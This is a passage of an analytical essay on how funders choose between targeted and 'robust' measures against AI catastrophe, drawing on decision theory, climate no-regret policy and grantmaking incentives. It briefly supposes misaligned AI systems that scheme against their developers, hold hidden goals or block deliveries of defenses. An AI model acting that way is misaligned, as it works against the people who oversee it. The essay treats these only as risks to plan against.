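Now suppose the funder could learn which threat was real before choosing. The funder would pay for alignment research if it was misalignment (a benefit of 10), misuse safeguards if it was misuse (6) and the robust measure if it was structural risk (3). Before learning the answer, the funder can expect

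$$0.7\times10+0.2\times6+0.1\times3=8.5$$

The value of information is the gain from learning something before choosing, which here is 8.5 − 7.0 = 1.5. A funder who always chooses the robust measure gets 3.0, which is 5.5 less than the informed funder. Only 1.5 of that shortfall comes from not knowing the answer, and the other 4.0 comes from ignoring what the funder already believes. Step 3 is wrong for this funder, because acting on a rough guess yields more than four-fifths of what certainty would.

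The result is very different for a funder who considers the three threats equally likely. Alignment research then has an expected value of 3.33, and the robust measure is only slightly worse at 3.0. Knowing the true threat would raise the expected value to (10 + 6 + 3)/3 = 6.33, so the value of information is 6.33 − 3.33 = 3.0.

Perfect knowledge is unrealistic, so the table also includes a study that identifies the true threat 80 percent of the time and wrongly indicates each of the other two threats 10 percent of the time.

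| Funder's beliefs | Always robust | Best bet now | After the study | Knowing the true threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 20 and 10 percent | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7.3 | 8.5 |
| Equal | 3.0 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 6.3 |

The study adds little for the first funder because it seldom changes the choice. If it pointed to structural risk, misalignment would still have a probability of about 41 percent, and alignment research would still be the best grant. This funder should give up less than 4 percent of the benefit, in money or delay, to get the study, while the funder with equal beliefs should be willing to give up as much as 37 percent.

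The charge of evasion is therefore strongest where the heuristic looks most harmless. A funder with evenly divided beliefs may reasonably accept the 0.33 gap between the robust measure and the best bet as a small loss in exchange for security. But that comparison leaves out a larger loss, the 3.0 that an answer would have been worth. The funder doesn't have to accept that loss, since it can fund both the robust measure and the study.

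The calculation assumes that someone can find the answer in time. Soares complains that people plan to change their minds once the evidence shows that alignment is hard, although his view predicts little advance evidence beyond what they already have. If he is right, no affordable study would be 80 percent reliable, and postponing the decision would gain little. The funder would then have to act on current beliefs.

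### When one measure turns out best for everything

A funder can also evade a question by deciding that its answer doesn't matter. In *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, Lewis (2016) imagines Oliver, who argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor says that she cares mainly about human welfare, Oliver concludes that donating to the opera is best for that too. She has reason to suspect that he likes opera and is looking for arguments to support it.

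Her suspicion has a statistical basis. Suppose 100 proposals each have one score for reducing misuse and another for reducing misalignment. If the scores are unrelated, the best proposal against misuse has a 1 in 100 chance of also being the best against misalignment. The chance that one proposal is the best under all three threat models is 1 in 10,000. In practice the scores are probably related, which makes agreement more likely, but Lewis gives two reasons why agreement at the very top usually remains unlikely. People who push hard for one goal tend to sacrifice the other, just as elite runners and throwers train differently. Chance also matters. The tennis player with the fastest serve, for example, is seldom the best player.

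Agreement is less surprising when there are few options, when the two scores are closely related, or when a few options are far better than the rest. The last condition may hold in AI safety, if Ord is right about how much opportunities differ.

Lewis doesn't object to the weaker claim that something is best for one purpose and pretty good for another. Most defenders of robust measures need only this, since a measure can have the highest expected value without being the best under any threat model, just as a decathlete can have the highest total without winning any event. His warning applies to someone who says that biosecurity is both the best defense against terrorists and the best defense against rogue AI. Andrew Snyder-Beattie didn't rely on any such claim when he argued for working on biology.

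A more useful warning sign is that someone's reasons change but their recommendations don't. Lewis describes people who come to believe that the far future matters most and then conclude that the animal charities they already supported are the best way to improve it. He argues that if the far future were now their main reason to support animal charities, they should be looking for the ones that do most to improve it, and that these would probably be different charities.

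Likewise, a biosecurity group that starts citing the danger from misaligned AI to justify its work should change its projects, for example by moving money from tracing the source of attacks to putting respirators in people's homes. If its projects stay the same, the group probably chose them first and added the argument afterward.

Bias doesn't make a conclusion false, and Lewis thinks Eleanor should usually keep talking to Oliver. To tell bias from expertise, he suggests comparing people who encountered opera before they thought about human welfare with people who thought about human welfare first. If the first group endorses Oliver's claim much more often, one of the two groups is probably biased. Nobody seems to have tried this with people who came to AI risk from biology.

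### Agreeing on the measure but not the reason

People sometimes have good reasons to leave a disagreement unsettled. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls the result an incompletely theorized agreement. In the kind that interests him most, people agree on a particular outcome and a modest reason for it, but not on the underlying principle. *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein, 1994) gives the example of a law protecting endangered species, which some people can support because they believe humans have obligations to nature, others because they want stable ecosystems, and others because they hope an obscure plant will yield a medicine.

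Sunstein thinks courts depend on incompletely theorized agreements. Judges disagree about basic values, have many cases to decide quickly, and must keep working together. They also owe one another respect, which is a reason not to attack a colleague's deepest commitments unless the case requires it. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) explains that when judges disagree on an abstraction, they move to something more specific. Stephen Breyer, who helped write the US sentencing guidelines, gave a similar account of why they followed past practice instead of a theory of punishment, saying there were good arguments "all over the place pointing in opposite directions".

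The idea carries over to AI policy, where someone who fears terrorists and someone who fears rogue AI can both support screening orders for synthetic DNA. Legislators then hear one proposal rather than two rival ones. Nanda describes something similar in research, calling interpretability a "robustly good approach" because many rough arguments favor it. He says that researchers often agree on what to do next despite very different motives. He adds that such work is harder to analyze than work based on one explicit argument, and that it could still do more harm than good.

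These agreements hold up best when they are specific. Sunstein distinguishes agreement on particular outcomes from agreement on a general principle that people then apply differently. For example, nearly everyone believes that murder is wrong, but people disagree about abortion. "Society should be resilient to AI" is a general principle of this kind, so its supporters may have agreed on very little.

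Even a specific agreement can fail if the parties have different reasons for it and those reasons affect the details. Suppose two groups agree to buy 30 million respirators. The group that fears terrorists is content to keep them in a warehouse, but a warehoused stockpile may be almost useless to the group that fears a rogue AI, which could block deliveries. The groups would have discovered the problem if they had discussed their reasons.

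Sunstein's defense also fits legislatures and grant committees, which have to reach agreement, better than it fits a donor who decides alone. And Sunstein writes mainly about disagreements over values, such as liberty and equality, that evidence may never settle, while many of the key disagreements about AI are partly factual. Experiments can provide some evidence about whether training gives AI systems hidden goals, but people who agree not to discuss the question may never fund those experiments.

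### Deadlines and the division of labor

A government preparing for a pandemic has to act before experts agree, just as a judge has to reach a verdict before philosophers agree about justice. Physical defenses take years to put in place, and the experts in the Delphi study still disagreed after reading one another's reasons. A funder who waits for them to agree could easily fund the defenses too late.

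Being short of time is a good reason to act before settling the cruxes, but it favors the robust measure only if the funder's beliefs already do, or if other people have to agree to the decision and will accept nothing else. Otherwise, the funder who puts misalignment at 70 percent and has no time to learn more should still fund alignment research, which is the best bet.

Another reply is that not everybody has to work on every question. An engineer who designs respirators doesn't need an opinion about alignment, and might do worse work after spending a year forming one. Soares would accept much of this. He says he would begin to think the odds favored humanity if 200 people were pursuing a hundred largely independent approaches to the hard problem, even if he was skeptical of each. For illustration, if the approaches were fully independent and each had a 2 percent chance of success, the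 chance that at least one succeeded would be 87 percent. He wants many more people to work on the hard problem, but that doesn't require everyone else to give up their own work.

A division of labor works only if someone does the difficult part. Each grantmaker may assume that others are studying the cruxes, especially if such studies produce few visible results, as in Wentworth's story about Alice. A grantmaker can check this assumption by trying to name the researchers working on the crux that matters most to its budget. A grantmaker that distributes hundreds of millions of dollars has less excuse for skipping this check than the engineer has for ignoring alignment, because resolving the crux could redirect much more money.

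### Cruxes inside the robust measures

The charge also overstates what robust measures can do. A measure that helps under every threat model doesn't necessarily "work on every answer", because two of the three cruxes in step 1, the speed of AI progress and the ability of defenses to keep up, affect misuse and misalignment alike. If the respirators arrive after dangerous AI does, they are useless whether the attacker is a terrorist or an AI system.

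Timing alone can change the choice. Take a funder who puts misalignment at 25 percent, misuse at 35 and structural risk at 40. The robust measure's expected value is 3.0, compared with 2.5 for alignment research and 2.1 for misuse safeguards, so it is the best bet. But the 3.0 assumes that the measure is in place when people need it. If the chance of that is below 83 percent, its expected value falls below 2.5 and alignment research is better. The funder who hoped to avoid a guess about AI now has to guess how fast it will advance and how fast governments can buy equipment. (Alignment research may also come too late, and the funder should discount it for that as well.)

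Other robust measures depend on different facts, such as whether operators install patches or whether an attacker is still active during recovery. Interpretability is a robust approach on Nanda's account, but Soares thinks it would solve the hard problem only if the tools kept working after an AI became far more capable, the AI's design made it easy to aim at a chosen goal, and researchers understood the AI well enough to aim it. He is skeptical of all three conditions, though he still wants people to build the tools.

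### A test for a particular choice

In *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, Buck Shlegeris (2020) recommends writing out an argument from beginning to end and putting a question mark beside each step that lacks support. He does this even when his only reason for a step is that people he considers smart believe it. The case for AI safety that convinced him as a teenager did not address timing. He says that if AI were 500 years away and another technology were going to transform the world in 20, nobody should be working on AI safety now.

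A funder can do the same with a robust measure by writing down the argument for it, picking out the crux, and asking whether the measure would be the best choice under either answer. It isn't enough for the measure to remain useful. In the example with three grants, the robust measure still yields 3 if misalignment is the real threat, but alignment research yields 10, so the robust measure is no longer the best choice. A funder who thinks the threats are equally likely should then try to find out more before committing the whole budget.

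For a health ministry that expects another pandemic like COVID-19, buying respirators for essential workers may make sense whichever view of AI is right, so the ministry can leave that question to others. But if it also wants protection against rogue AI, whether to store the respirators or hand them out in advance depends on which view is right.

Some of the questions that funding decisions depend on are easy to answer. Someone funding faster patching for small water utilities could phone 50 of them and ask how long they take to install an update. If most take months, the money should go to separate networks and manual controls instead. It is far harder to find out whether training produces AI systems that scheme against their developers. A funder who can't learn the answer in time has to choose based on current beliefs, but should write down which answer the choice assumes, so that new evidence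 can change the next grant.

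## No-regret measures in climate policy and their record

Governments have been choosing no-regret climate measures for more than three decades. Because they were unsure how dangerous warming would be, they looked for measures that would be worthwhile however much the climate changed. Researchers have since compared the results of some of these measures with what was promised, which nobody can yet do for hedges against AI catastrophe.

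### From saving energy to preparing for storms

In the summer of 1988, during severe heatwaves and drought in North America, governments and scientists met to discuss the changing atmosphere. According to Warrilow (2017), Britain wanted to recognize the risk, take "no-regrets" measures to reduce its own contribution, and pay for research to reduce the uncertainty. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, was then starting work on its first report. It assigned the question of how to respond to a working group chaired by the United States, which first met in January 1989.

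At that time, no-regret measures mostly meant ways of using less energy. Insulating a house lowers the heating bill, so the owner gains even if the climate hardly changes. Efficiency was still central to climate plans in 2013, when the International Energy Agency outlined policies meant to limit warming without harming economic growth. Under these policies, nearly half of the emission cuts in 2020 were to come from using energy more efficiently.

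The phrase "no-regret" later spread to adaptation, which means adjusting to a changing climate rather than preventing the change. A flood warning system is the typical example, because it helps with floods that already happen. In 2012 the IPCC called "low-regrets" measures starting points for dealing with extreme weather. *The Use of Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024) recounts how the IPCC has also taken up methods for making decisions under deep uncertainty, including robust decision making, which RAND developed.

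### Hallegatte's five strategies

The economist Stéphane Hallegatte wrote the best-known guide to such choices, *Strategies to adapt to an uncertain climate change* (2009). He thought that precise information about future local climates wouldn't arrive soon enough for people building roads, drains and houses, so they should look for designs that cope with many possible climates rather than the best design for one projected climate. The table lists his five strategies, with examples mostly from his 2010 slides.

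| Strategy | Example | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret measures | Better building standards | They pay off in today's climate |
| Reversible choices | Stricter limits on where people may build | A city can relax a limit more easily than it can move a suburb |
| Cheap safety margins | Larger drains in Copenhagen | Extra capacity costs little during construction and a lot afterward |
| Soft strategies | Financial arrangements and long-term planning | Institutions can change course more easily than concrete |
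| Shorter time horizons | Shorter-lived housing where hurricanes strike | Owners rebuild sooner, when they know more |

Only the first strategy is free of regret. The others accept a small certain cost to avoid a large possible one.

Devpolicy Blog's *Getting real about adaptation to climate change* illustrates reversibility with a dike. A town that may need one can buy the land now and build later, or sell the land if the sea doesn't rise much. Suppose the land costs $10 million, the dike costs $90 million, and there is a 40 percent chance that the town will need it, in which case it prevents $200 million of damage. Building everything now loses $20 million on average. Buying the land now and building only if necessary gains $40 million on average, if the town can resell the land at the same price. If the town waits to buy and others build on the land, raising its price to $60 million, the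 average gain is only $20 million, so half of the $40 million comes from buying the land early.

### The case for early warning

The Global Commission on Adaptation published the most widely quoted estimates in 2019. Investing $1.8 trillion in five areas between 2020 and 2030 could produce $7.1 trillion in net benefits, according to the World Resources Institute (WRI, 2019). The estimated benefits were two to ten times the costs, and sometimes more.

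Early-warning systems were at the top of that range. The commission estimated that 24 hours' notice of a storm or heatwave can cut the damage by 30 percent, since people have time to leave, move their vehicles and animals, and protect buildings. Warnings cost little because they mostly require instruments, forecasts and messages, and they work in any climate that has storms.

However, these estimates are forecasts of what future spending would achieve, made by a body that wanted governments to spend more. The commission also counted a "triple dividend", which IISD (2019) describes as avoided losses, economic gains from innovation, and social and environmental benefits. The last two are much harder to measure than avoided losses. Even if the average benefit-cost ratio is good, warnings don't help villagers who never receive them or have nowhere to go.

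A measure with a high ratio also isn't necessarily no-regret, because some of its benefits may depend on warming. Suppose four-fifths of them do. If the climate stopped changing, a measure with a ratio of 10 to 1 would still return $2 for every dollar spent, but one with a ratio of 2 to 1 would return only 40 cents. The case for early warning is therefore much safer than the case for measures at the bottom of the commission's range.

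### The home energy retrofits

Economists' tests cast doubt on home insulation, which had looked just as safe. In *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver*, Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2018) studied the Weatherization Assistance Program, the largest American program for making homes more efficient. It had provided free improvements to the homes of over 7 million low-income households since 1976. Before any work began, an auditor entered details of the house into a computer model, and the program paid only for improvements projected to save at least a dollar for every dollar spent.

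The researchers couldn't bar eligible families from a federal program, so they randomized encouragement. They chose about a quarter of roughly 30,000 eligible households in Michigan at random. Their staff made almost 7,000 visits to these homes and more than 32,000 phone calls, many of them automated, and helped with the paperwork. About 6 percent of the encouraged households got the improvements, compared with less than 1 percent of the rest.

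The difference in energy use between the two groups shows how much the work saved. If encouragement led an extra 5 percent of households to have their homes improved, and the encouraged group's energy use fell by 1 percent overall, then the work must have cut energy use in those extra homes by about 20 percent. Fowlie and colleagues found a saving of roughly that size, which was less than a third of what was expected.

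| Average for an improved home | Model's projection | Trial's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Energy saved per year, in millions of British thermal units | 56 | 17 |
| Money saved per year | $653 | $233 |
| Annual return if the household had paid, over 16 years | 11.9% | −2.3% |
| Annual return to society, over 16 years | 3.1% | −7.8% |
| Cost of avoiding a ton of carbon dioxide | $38 | $201 |

The improvements cost $4,585 on average. Saving $233 a year for 16 years comes to about $3,700, so a household that had paid for the work wouldn't have got its money back, even before counting interest.

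The return to society is lower than the return to the household because gas and electricity bills include a share of the fixed cost of pipes and wires. When one family uses less, the utility charges other customers more to cover that cost. Even on the model's projections, the return to society was only 3.1 percent a year, including the benefit of lower emissions. The program was therefore a doubtful no-regret measure from the start, although it looked excellent if one counted only the household's savings.

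The disappointing savings could be due to a rebound effect, in which people heat their homes more once heating is cheaper. To test this, Fowlie and colleagues sent surveyors to measure indoor temperatures on cold days. Improved homes were about 0.65 degrees Fahrenheit warmer, a difference that could be due to chance, and their owners set the thermostat slightly lower. The researchers attribute the shortfall to the model, which overestimated how much gas these homes had used before the work by more than 25 percent. They also note that contractors face no penalty when savings fall short.

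The trial covered only low-income homes in one state, and its estimate of a 20 percent saving has a margin of error of about 16 points either way. A saving about twice as large, at the edge of that range, would have covered the cost. The model's projection of about 60 percent is far outside the range. A non-randomized study of another program found that homes saved 29 percent of the gas that engineers had predicted, so the gap between predicted and actual savings probably isn't limited to Michigan.

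The US Department of Energy claimed that the program also prevented deaths, a benefit it valued at nearly $5,000 per home. Fowlie and colleagues trace this claim to a survey question about whether anyone had needed medical care because the home was too cold or too hot. They find little reason to believe the claim, and report that the program's work on the homes raised indoor levels of radon and formaldehyde.

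### Why good bargains stay on the shelf

Households leave many improvements undone that should, on paper, save them money, a pattern economists call the efficiency gap. Economists have usually explained it by barriers such as poor information, trouble borrowing, or landlords having to pay for insulation while tenants get the lower bills. Manish Bapna of the World Resources Institute gave a similar explanation when Devex asked why governments weren't investing in adaptation despite such high returns. He said governments didn't grasp how severe the risk was and found it hard to know how to respond.

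Fowlie and colleagues suggest that the returns may be lower than advertised. Hidden costs are part of the reason. The work in Michigan was free, but applicants had to produce utility bills, proof of earnings, the deeds to the house and social security cards for everyone living there, and the wait could exceed a year. The returns in the table also exclude the cost of persuading and helping people, which was over $1,000 for each additional home.

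People also carry out good measures first, so the ones left over are worse than average. Suppose 50 of 100 proposed measures pay for themselves and the other 50 only seem to. If people have already adopted 40 of the good ones and ten of the bad ones, only ten of the remaining 50 are worth doing. If nobody has adopted a measure that seems to pay for itself, that is some evidence against it, unless its supporters can identify what prevented its adoption and show that the barrier is real.

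### Stopping after the first step

Preston, Mustelin and Maloney (2015), in *Climate Adaptation Heuristics and the Science/Policy Divide*, examined how writers on adaptation use rules of thumb. They found 108 documents from 2003 to 2012 with phrases such as "no regrets", "low regrets" or "win-win", of which 71 endorsed the idea and only three criticized it. This suggests that few people had tested the idea, but it doesn't show that the idea is wrong.

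Preston and colleagues object that writers mean different things by "no regrets". Some mean that a measure has side benefits, others that it is worthwhile in every future climate, and few say whose regret counts. A measure that benefits a city may harm the families it displaces. The label also hides opportunity costs, since the money could have been spent on something else.

Preston and colleagues' more serious objection is that no-regret measures are usually too small. People choose these measures because they are safe, but the measures soon reach the limit of what they can do, and someone then has to take larger and riskier steps. By then people have often lost interest, because they feel they have already acted, which psychologists call single-action bias. Preston and colleagues still encourage no-regret measures, as long as planners decide beforehand what will follow.

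Bold measures can also be maladaptive, meaning that they leave people worse off or more vulnerable. Preston and colleagues cite Melbourne, where critics applied the term to large water projects that the city built partly because climate projections showed declining rainfall. Hallegatte advised against relying on forecasts, so Melbourne's experience is evidence against large irreversible bets rather than against no-regret measures.

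Adaptive pathways are meant to avoid both mistakes. Planners lay out a sequence of measures in advance and the signs that should trigger each one. The best-known example is Thames Estuary 2100, the British Environment Agency's plan for protecting London from tidal floods. Its planners maintain and raise the existing defenses, monitor the sea, and leave the decision about improving or replacing the Thames Barrier until around the middle of the century, instead of relying on one forecast of sea level.

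The trigger has to allow for the time that construction takes. If a barrier can cope with a rise of $T$, the sea rises at a rate $v$, and a replacement takes $L$ years, work has to start when the rise reaches

$$T-vL$$

Suppose the barrier copes with 100 centimeters of sea level rise and a new one takes 25 years. Work has to start at 75 centimeters if the sea rises by 1 centimeter a year, and at 50 if it rises by 2. Planners who expected the slower rate and got the faster one would leave the city short of protection for over 12 years. A pathway therefore needs a fairly good forecast for the next few decades, but not an accurate one for the whole century.

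### What countries have paid for

Thirty years of advice about no-regret measures haven't led to as much spending as their supporters want. The UN Environment Programme's 2026 report on adaptation estimates that developing countries will need about $305 billion a year by 2035. Mail & Guardian's *Climate adaptation funding falling far short of what countries need* (2026) reports that they received $28.2 to $31.7 billion in public money from developed countries in 2024, about a tenth of the estimated 2035 need. Even if donors tripled their funding by 2035, they would cover 20 to 29 percent of the need. Developing countries' own governments spend about $50 billion a year on adaptation.

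The estimate of need is rough. The previous edition, UNEP's *Adaptation Gap Report 2025* (2025), put it at $310 billion based on models and $365 billion based on countries' own plans, which governments write partly to attract funding. These estimates may also include measures that would not pay for themselves.

The 2026 report also examined 111 investments. According to Down To Earth's *$305 billion needed, $28 billion delivered*, only 15 had a strong adaptation rationale, 75 treated resilience as a secondary benefit, and 21 had no direct adaptation focus. Some of these may be good projects with real side benefits, but a term as broad as "resilience" makes it easy to relabel work that people would have done anyway.

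### Does adaptation weaken the effort to cut emissions?

For years many people in climate policy treated adaptation as almost taboo. They feared that governments would do less to cut emissions (mitigation) if they expected societies to cope with warming, a problem known as moral hazard.

Economic theory partly supports the fear that adaptation will weaken efforts to cut emissions. Suppose each ton of carbon dioxide does $100 of damage, and adaptation lowers this to $80. A government that weighs costs against benefits will then drop emission cuts that cost between $80 and $100 a ton. That would be reasonable if the protection were real and reached the people at risk. But a government might cut emissions less because of adaptation plans it never carries out, or protect its own citizens and leave others with the damage. Adaptation and emission cuts also compete for money, though Shalizi and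 Lecocq (2009), in *To Mitigate or to Adapt*, argue for treating them as one portfolio.

There is little direct evidence on whether adaptation has weakened efforts to cut emissions, but what there is suggests that the effect has been small. Survey experiments have generally found that people who learn about adaptation don't become much less willing to support emission cuts, and sometimes become more willing, though survey answers don't show how a finance ministry will divide its budget. Funding figures are perhaps better evidence. International spending on adaptation is so low that it can't have displaced much else, so the slow progress on emissions must have other causes. In addition, the people who adapt, such as a mayor who raises a flood wall, are often not the ones who decide about emissions.

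The taboo itself had a cost, because countries that put off discussing adaptation lost years in which they could have prepared.

### What carries over to AI risk

The retrofit trial is the most useful lesson for funders of robust measures against AI risk. The program had strict rules, a plausible mechanism and decades of experience, yet it delivered only about 30 percent of the promised energy savings. In the earlier example with three grants, a robust measure with the same shortfall would yield 0.9 under each threat model instead of 3. The trial is a reason to test whatever can be tested, but not a reason to favor targeted work, since alignment research might fall short by as much or more.

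Respirators are a good candidate for a trial. A funder could give them to several hundred randomly chosen households, visit unannounced a year later, and count how many people can find theirs, fit it and wear it for an afternoon. In Michigan, about 94 percent of the households encouraged to get free home improvements didn't get them, which suggests that this number may be low. It would be much better to find that out before buying 340 million respirators.

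Climate policy also offers a stricter test than whether a measure helps under several threat models. The test is whether the measure would be worth its cost even if AI never became dangerous. Respirators might pass because they help in natural pandemics, and faster patching because it helps against ordinary criminals. A funder can then rely mainly on the most certain benefits. But the test would rule out most work on misalignment, and Preston and colleagues' warning applies to the measures that pass. Those measures may be far too small for the danger, and paying for them may make people feel they have done enough. A funder who buys respirators should therefore write down the next step and what would trigger it.

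The comparison fails partly because the climate doesn't adapt to defenses. A flood wall doesn't cause a drought, but terrorists and misaligned AI systems can switch to another route when one is blocked. Even in a good trial, therefore, researchers can measure how many particles a mask stops, but not whether an attacker would still choose a pathogen once everyone had a mask.

The probabilities are also better known for climate than for AI. Meteorologists have long records of storms and floods, and estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, though wide, have been stable for decades. The planners on the Thames could therefore list the plausible sea levels and check their defenses against each one. Nobody has a comparable list for AI. The lack of one makes flexible measures more attractive, but also makes it much harder to know whether a measure works in every future that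 matters.

Finally, climate policy has had more time. The Michigan trial began in 2011 and its final results appeared in 2018, soon enough to improve programs that will run for decades. An adaptive pathway for AI would have much less time. If a crash program for biological defenses takes two and a half years, as Snyder-Beattie estimates, a warning sign that comes six months before the danger is almost useless as a trigger. For measures that take that long, funders have to start before a clear warning sign appears and test the parts as they go.

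## Why cross-cutting measures lack champions

Someone has to pay for a respirator stockpile years before anyone needs it, but large funders usually divide their money among programs that each handle one kind of risk. A measure that reduces several risks, as a stockpile does, may not be the best buy for any one program. The most useful measure can therefore go unfunded even when everyone involved does their job well.

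### Second in every budget

Suppose a foundation has separate programs for misuse, misalignment and structural risk, each able to make one $10 million grant. The table shows how much risk each proposal would remove, in illustrative units that are the same in every column.

| Proposal | Misuse | Misalignment | Structural risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse safeguards | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Alignment research | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
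| Treaty work | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Cross-cutting measure | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |

Each program also receives weaker proposals, none of which would remove more than 4 units of risk. The staff of each program count only the benefit in their own column, so the cross-cutting measure comes second in all three programs and gets no funding. The winning grants remove 27 units. A single committee choosing the best three proposals by their totals would replace the treaty work with the cross-cutting measure and remove 37 units.

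More generally, suppose each of $n$ programs has a specialized proposal worth $b$, and the cross-cutting measure is worth $c$ in every column. No program funds the measure if $c$ is less than $b$, but it has the largest total if $nc$ is more than $b$. The programs therefore wrongly pass it over when

$$\frac{b}{n}<c<b$$

With three programs and a $b$ of 9, this happens to any measure worth between 3 and 9 in each column. The programs would also turn down a measure worth 2 in each, and rightly, since its total is only 6. An outsider who sees only that every program declined can't tell the two cases apart.

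The programs could split the cost of the cross-cutting measure, assuming they can fund part of a specialized proposal for a proportional part of its benefit. If each pays a third, the misuse program ends up with 12.7 units in its column instead of 10, and the other two also gain. But each would gain even more if the others paid the full cost. If the misuse and misalignment programs paid $5 million each, they would still do better than before, and the structural program would get 14 units instead of the 11.3 it gets by paying its share. If all three wait for the others to pay, the measure goes unfunded.

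Economists call something a public good if its provider can't exclude anyone from the benefit and one person's use leaves no less for others. Preventing a pandemic is a clear case. People tend to pay too little for public goods because they benefit whether or not they pay. The OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit arm, uses this reasoning to justify funding shared medical data. Mahajan and Trefethen write in *Public Data for Health* (2026) that some very valuable datasets may never exist because no single institution has enough incentive or capacity to fund them.

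### When one body pays and another gains

The wrong-pockets problem arises when one organization would pay for a measure but others would get most of the savings. Suppose a school district could install air filters for $1 million, and the filters would save $2 million by preventing illness. If $300,000 of that goes to the district and the rest to hospitals, employers and parents, the district loses $700,000 on a project whose total savings are twice its cost. The same problem occurs within governments. A health ministry would probably buy a respirator stockpile, but if the stockpile deterred a biological attack, much of the credit would go to the defense ministry. A similar problem may help explain why funding for other countries' climate adaptation is so low.

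Private companies might fill the gap if they could find customers. Investors have put about $49 million into three young biosecurity companies, Valthos, Red Queen Bio and Aclid. But the main customer for defenses against engineered pandemics is the government, and its demand is hard to predict, so start-ups can't easily plan around it. For 2026 the Trump administration proposed cutting about 36 percent of the budget of BARDA, the US agency that pays for developing emergency vaccines and drugs. Congress refused and raised the budget slightly. Firms that screen DNA orders can also sell to DNA manufacturers, a much smaller market.

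An attack would bring in public money, so these investors are partly betting on one. After the anthrax letters of 2001, US spending on biodefense rose from about $700 million to about $4 billion in a year, and it reached nearly $8 billion in 2005. Much of the money went to defenses against anthrax. In 2021, a congressional investigation found that one company's anthrax vaccine had taken up nearly half the budget of the national medical stockpile over the previous decade. Anthrax doesn't spread from person to person, so this vaccine would do nothing in most of the pandemics that worry biosecurity specialists. The attack created a much stronger champion for this targeted measure than for masks and clean air.

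### Where people choose to work

Career incentives add to the problem. Some people who work on catastrophic risks think too many of their colleagues have moved into AI and too few remain in biosecurity. They suspect AI attracts people because it is new, moves fast and has higher status, and because experience with it helps in getting the next job. They say biosecurity already has a plan and available money but lacks ambitious people to run large projects, many of whom wouldn't need training in biology.

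Others accept that people have moved but explain it differently. Researchers hesitate to discuss the worst biological threats openly for fear of giving attackers ideas, so newcomers have trouble entering the field. The case that misaligned AI could cause human extinction may also be stronger than the case that biological threats could. If that is the main reason, people are moving toward the larger risk, which may be a good allocation of effort. These accounts rest on personal impressions rather than counts of who moved and why.

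Status can favor targeted work even within one organization. An alignment researcher who makes a breakthrough will impress the people who hire alignment researchers. But someone who persuades three departments to buy air filters has helped each one a little, and may not be the obvious person for any of them to promote.

### What happens to research that crosses fields

The best data on how specialists treat proposals that only partly fit their field come from academic research funding. In *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016) calculated success rates using all 18,476 proposals submitted to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme over five years, including those that were rejected.

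Applicants to the program choose from 1,238 research codes and state what percentage of the project falls under each. Bromham and colleagues adapted a measure of biodiversity to turn these percentages into an interdisciplinarity score from 0 to 1. The score is higher when the work is split more evenly among fields and when the fields are further apart, so biology combined with art scores higher than biochemistry combined with genetics. On their fitted curve, a proposal in a single field had about a 20.5 percent chance of funding, and one with the maximum score had about a 14.7 percent chance.

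The penalty remained after controlling for the year, the main research field, the number of investigators and the type of university. It also appeared in nearly every field, which rules out the possibility that combining two fields simply averages their success rates. In that case, applicants from poorly funded fields would have gained by teaming up with better-funded ones, but they mostly did worse too.

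But the study had no independent measure of quality, and Bromham and colleagues accept that the average interdisciplinary proposal may be worse than the average specialized one. The study also applies only loosely to AI safety, because a measure that helps under several threat models need not be interdisciplinary. Designing a respirator, for example, may take only engineering. The study is therefore better evidence about panels of specialists than about robust measures.

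For *Partial and particularistic*, Oxley (2025) observed grant panels at a wide variety of funding organizations and interviewed their members. Reviewers tended to judge only part of a proposal and to favor their own field's way of thinking, and the panel's procedures and discussions could reinforce this. Bammer, in *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded*, adds that reviewers from a single discipline may be ill-equipped to judge how a project plans to combine several. A virologist reviewing a respirator program might likewise find nothing in it of interest to virologists.

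Crossing fields doesn't seem to ruin careers. *Interdisciplinary researchers attain better performance in funding* (Sun, Livan and colleagues, 2021) used 44,419 British grants to compare researchers who had won money from at least two of the country's seven research councils with researchers funded by only one. It matched 709 pairs with similar records up to 2010. Over the next eight years, the researchers funded by several councils won more grants and larger ones. The study had no data on rejected proposals, so they may have made up for a lower success rate by applying more often, which doesn't help a measure that needs money by a deadline.

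### Who pays for resilience to AI

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest private funders of work on catastrophic risks. It runs most of this work through two funds, one for AI and one for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. A third fund complements them and can take proposals that suit neither.

The division is less strict than it sounds. In its 2026 call for proposals, Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team cites several ways AI could increase existential risk, including making biological weapons easier for bad actors to develop, so the team evidently considers more than natural disease when it judges grants. In Open Philanthropy's earlier list of grants, $2.3 million for advocacy on global catastrophic risks in general appears under the AI focus area. A specialized program can therefore fund a broad project, though the project then competes with the ones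 that program favors.

Respirators also have a champion. Longterm Wiki, an online reference, lists respiratory protection among the biosecurity fund's key initiatives and reports that the fund has given more than $260 million across 140 grants. That total is less than the $300 million that Snyder-Beattie estimates it would cost to equip America's essential workers. One committed program can develop a measure but may be unable to buy enough of it to help everyone else.

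Some governments and companies have also taken up resilience as its own subject. The UK's AI Security Institute has started a societal resilience program that studies how people use AI in practice. Goemans and colleagues give the example of financial instability caused by autonomous AI agents, which a program on weapons or misalignment might well miss. As they describe it, the resilience program produces knowledge, but somebody else would still have to pay for equipment and repairs.

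The OpenAI Foundation has promised the most money. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) reports that the foundation had committed $25 billion to health research and AI resilience without saying how fast it would spend the money. In spring 2026 OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba named biology, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people as the resilience program's four areas. His *Resilience in the age of AI* favors biological defenses that work against any pathogen and cybersecurity for organizations that can't afford their own. He wrote that the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in grants and would announce them soon.

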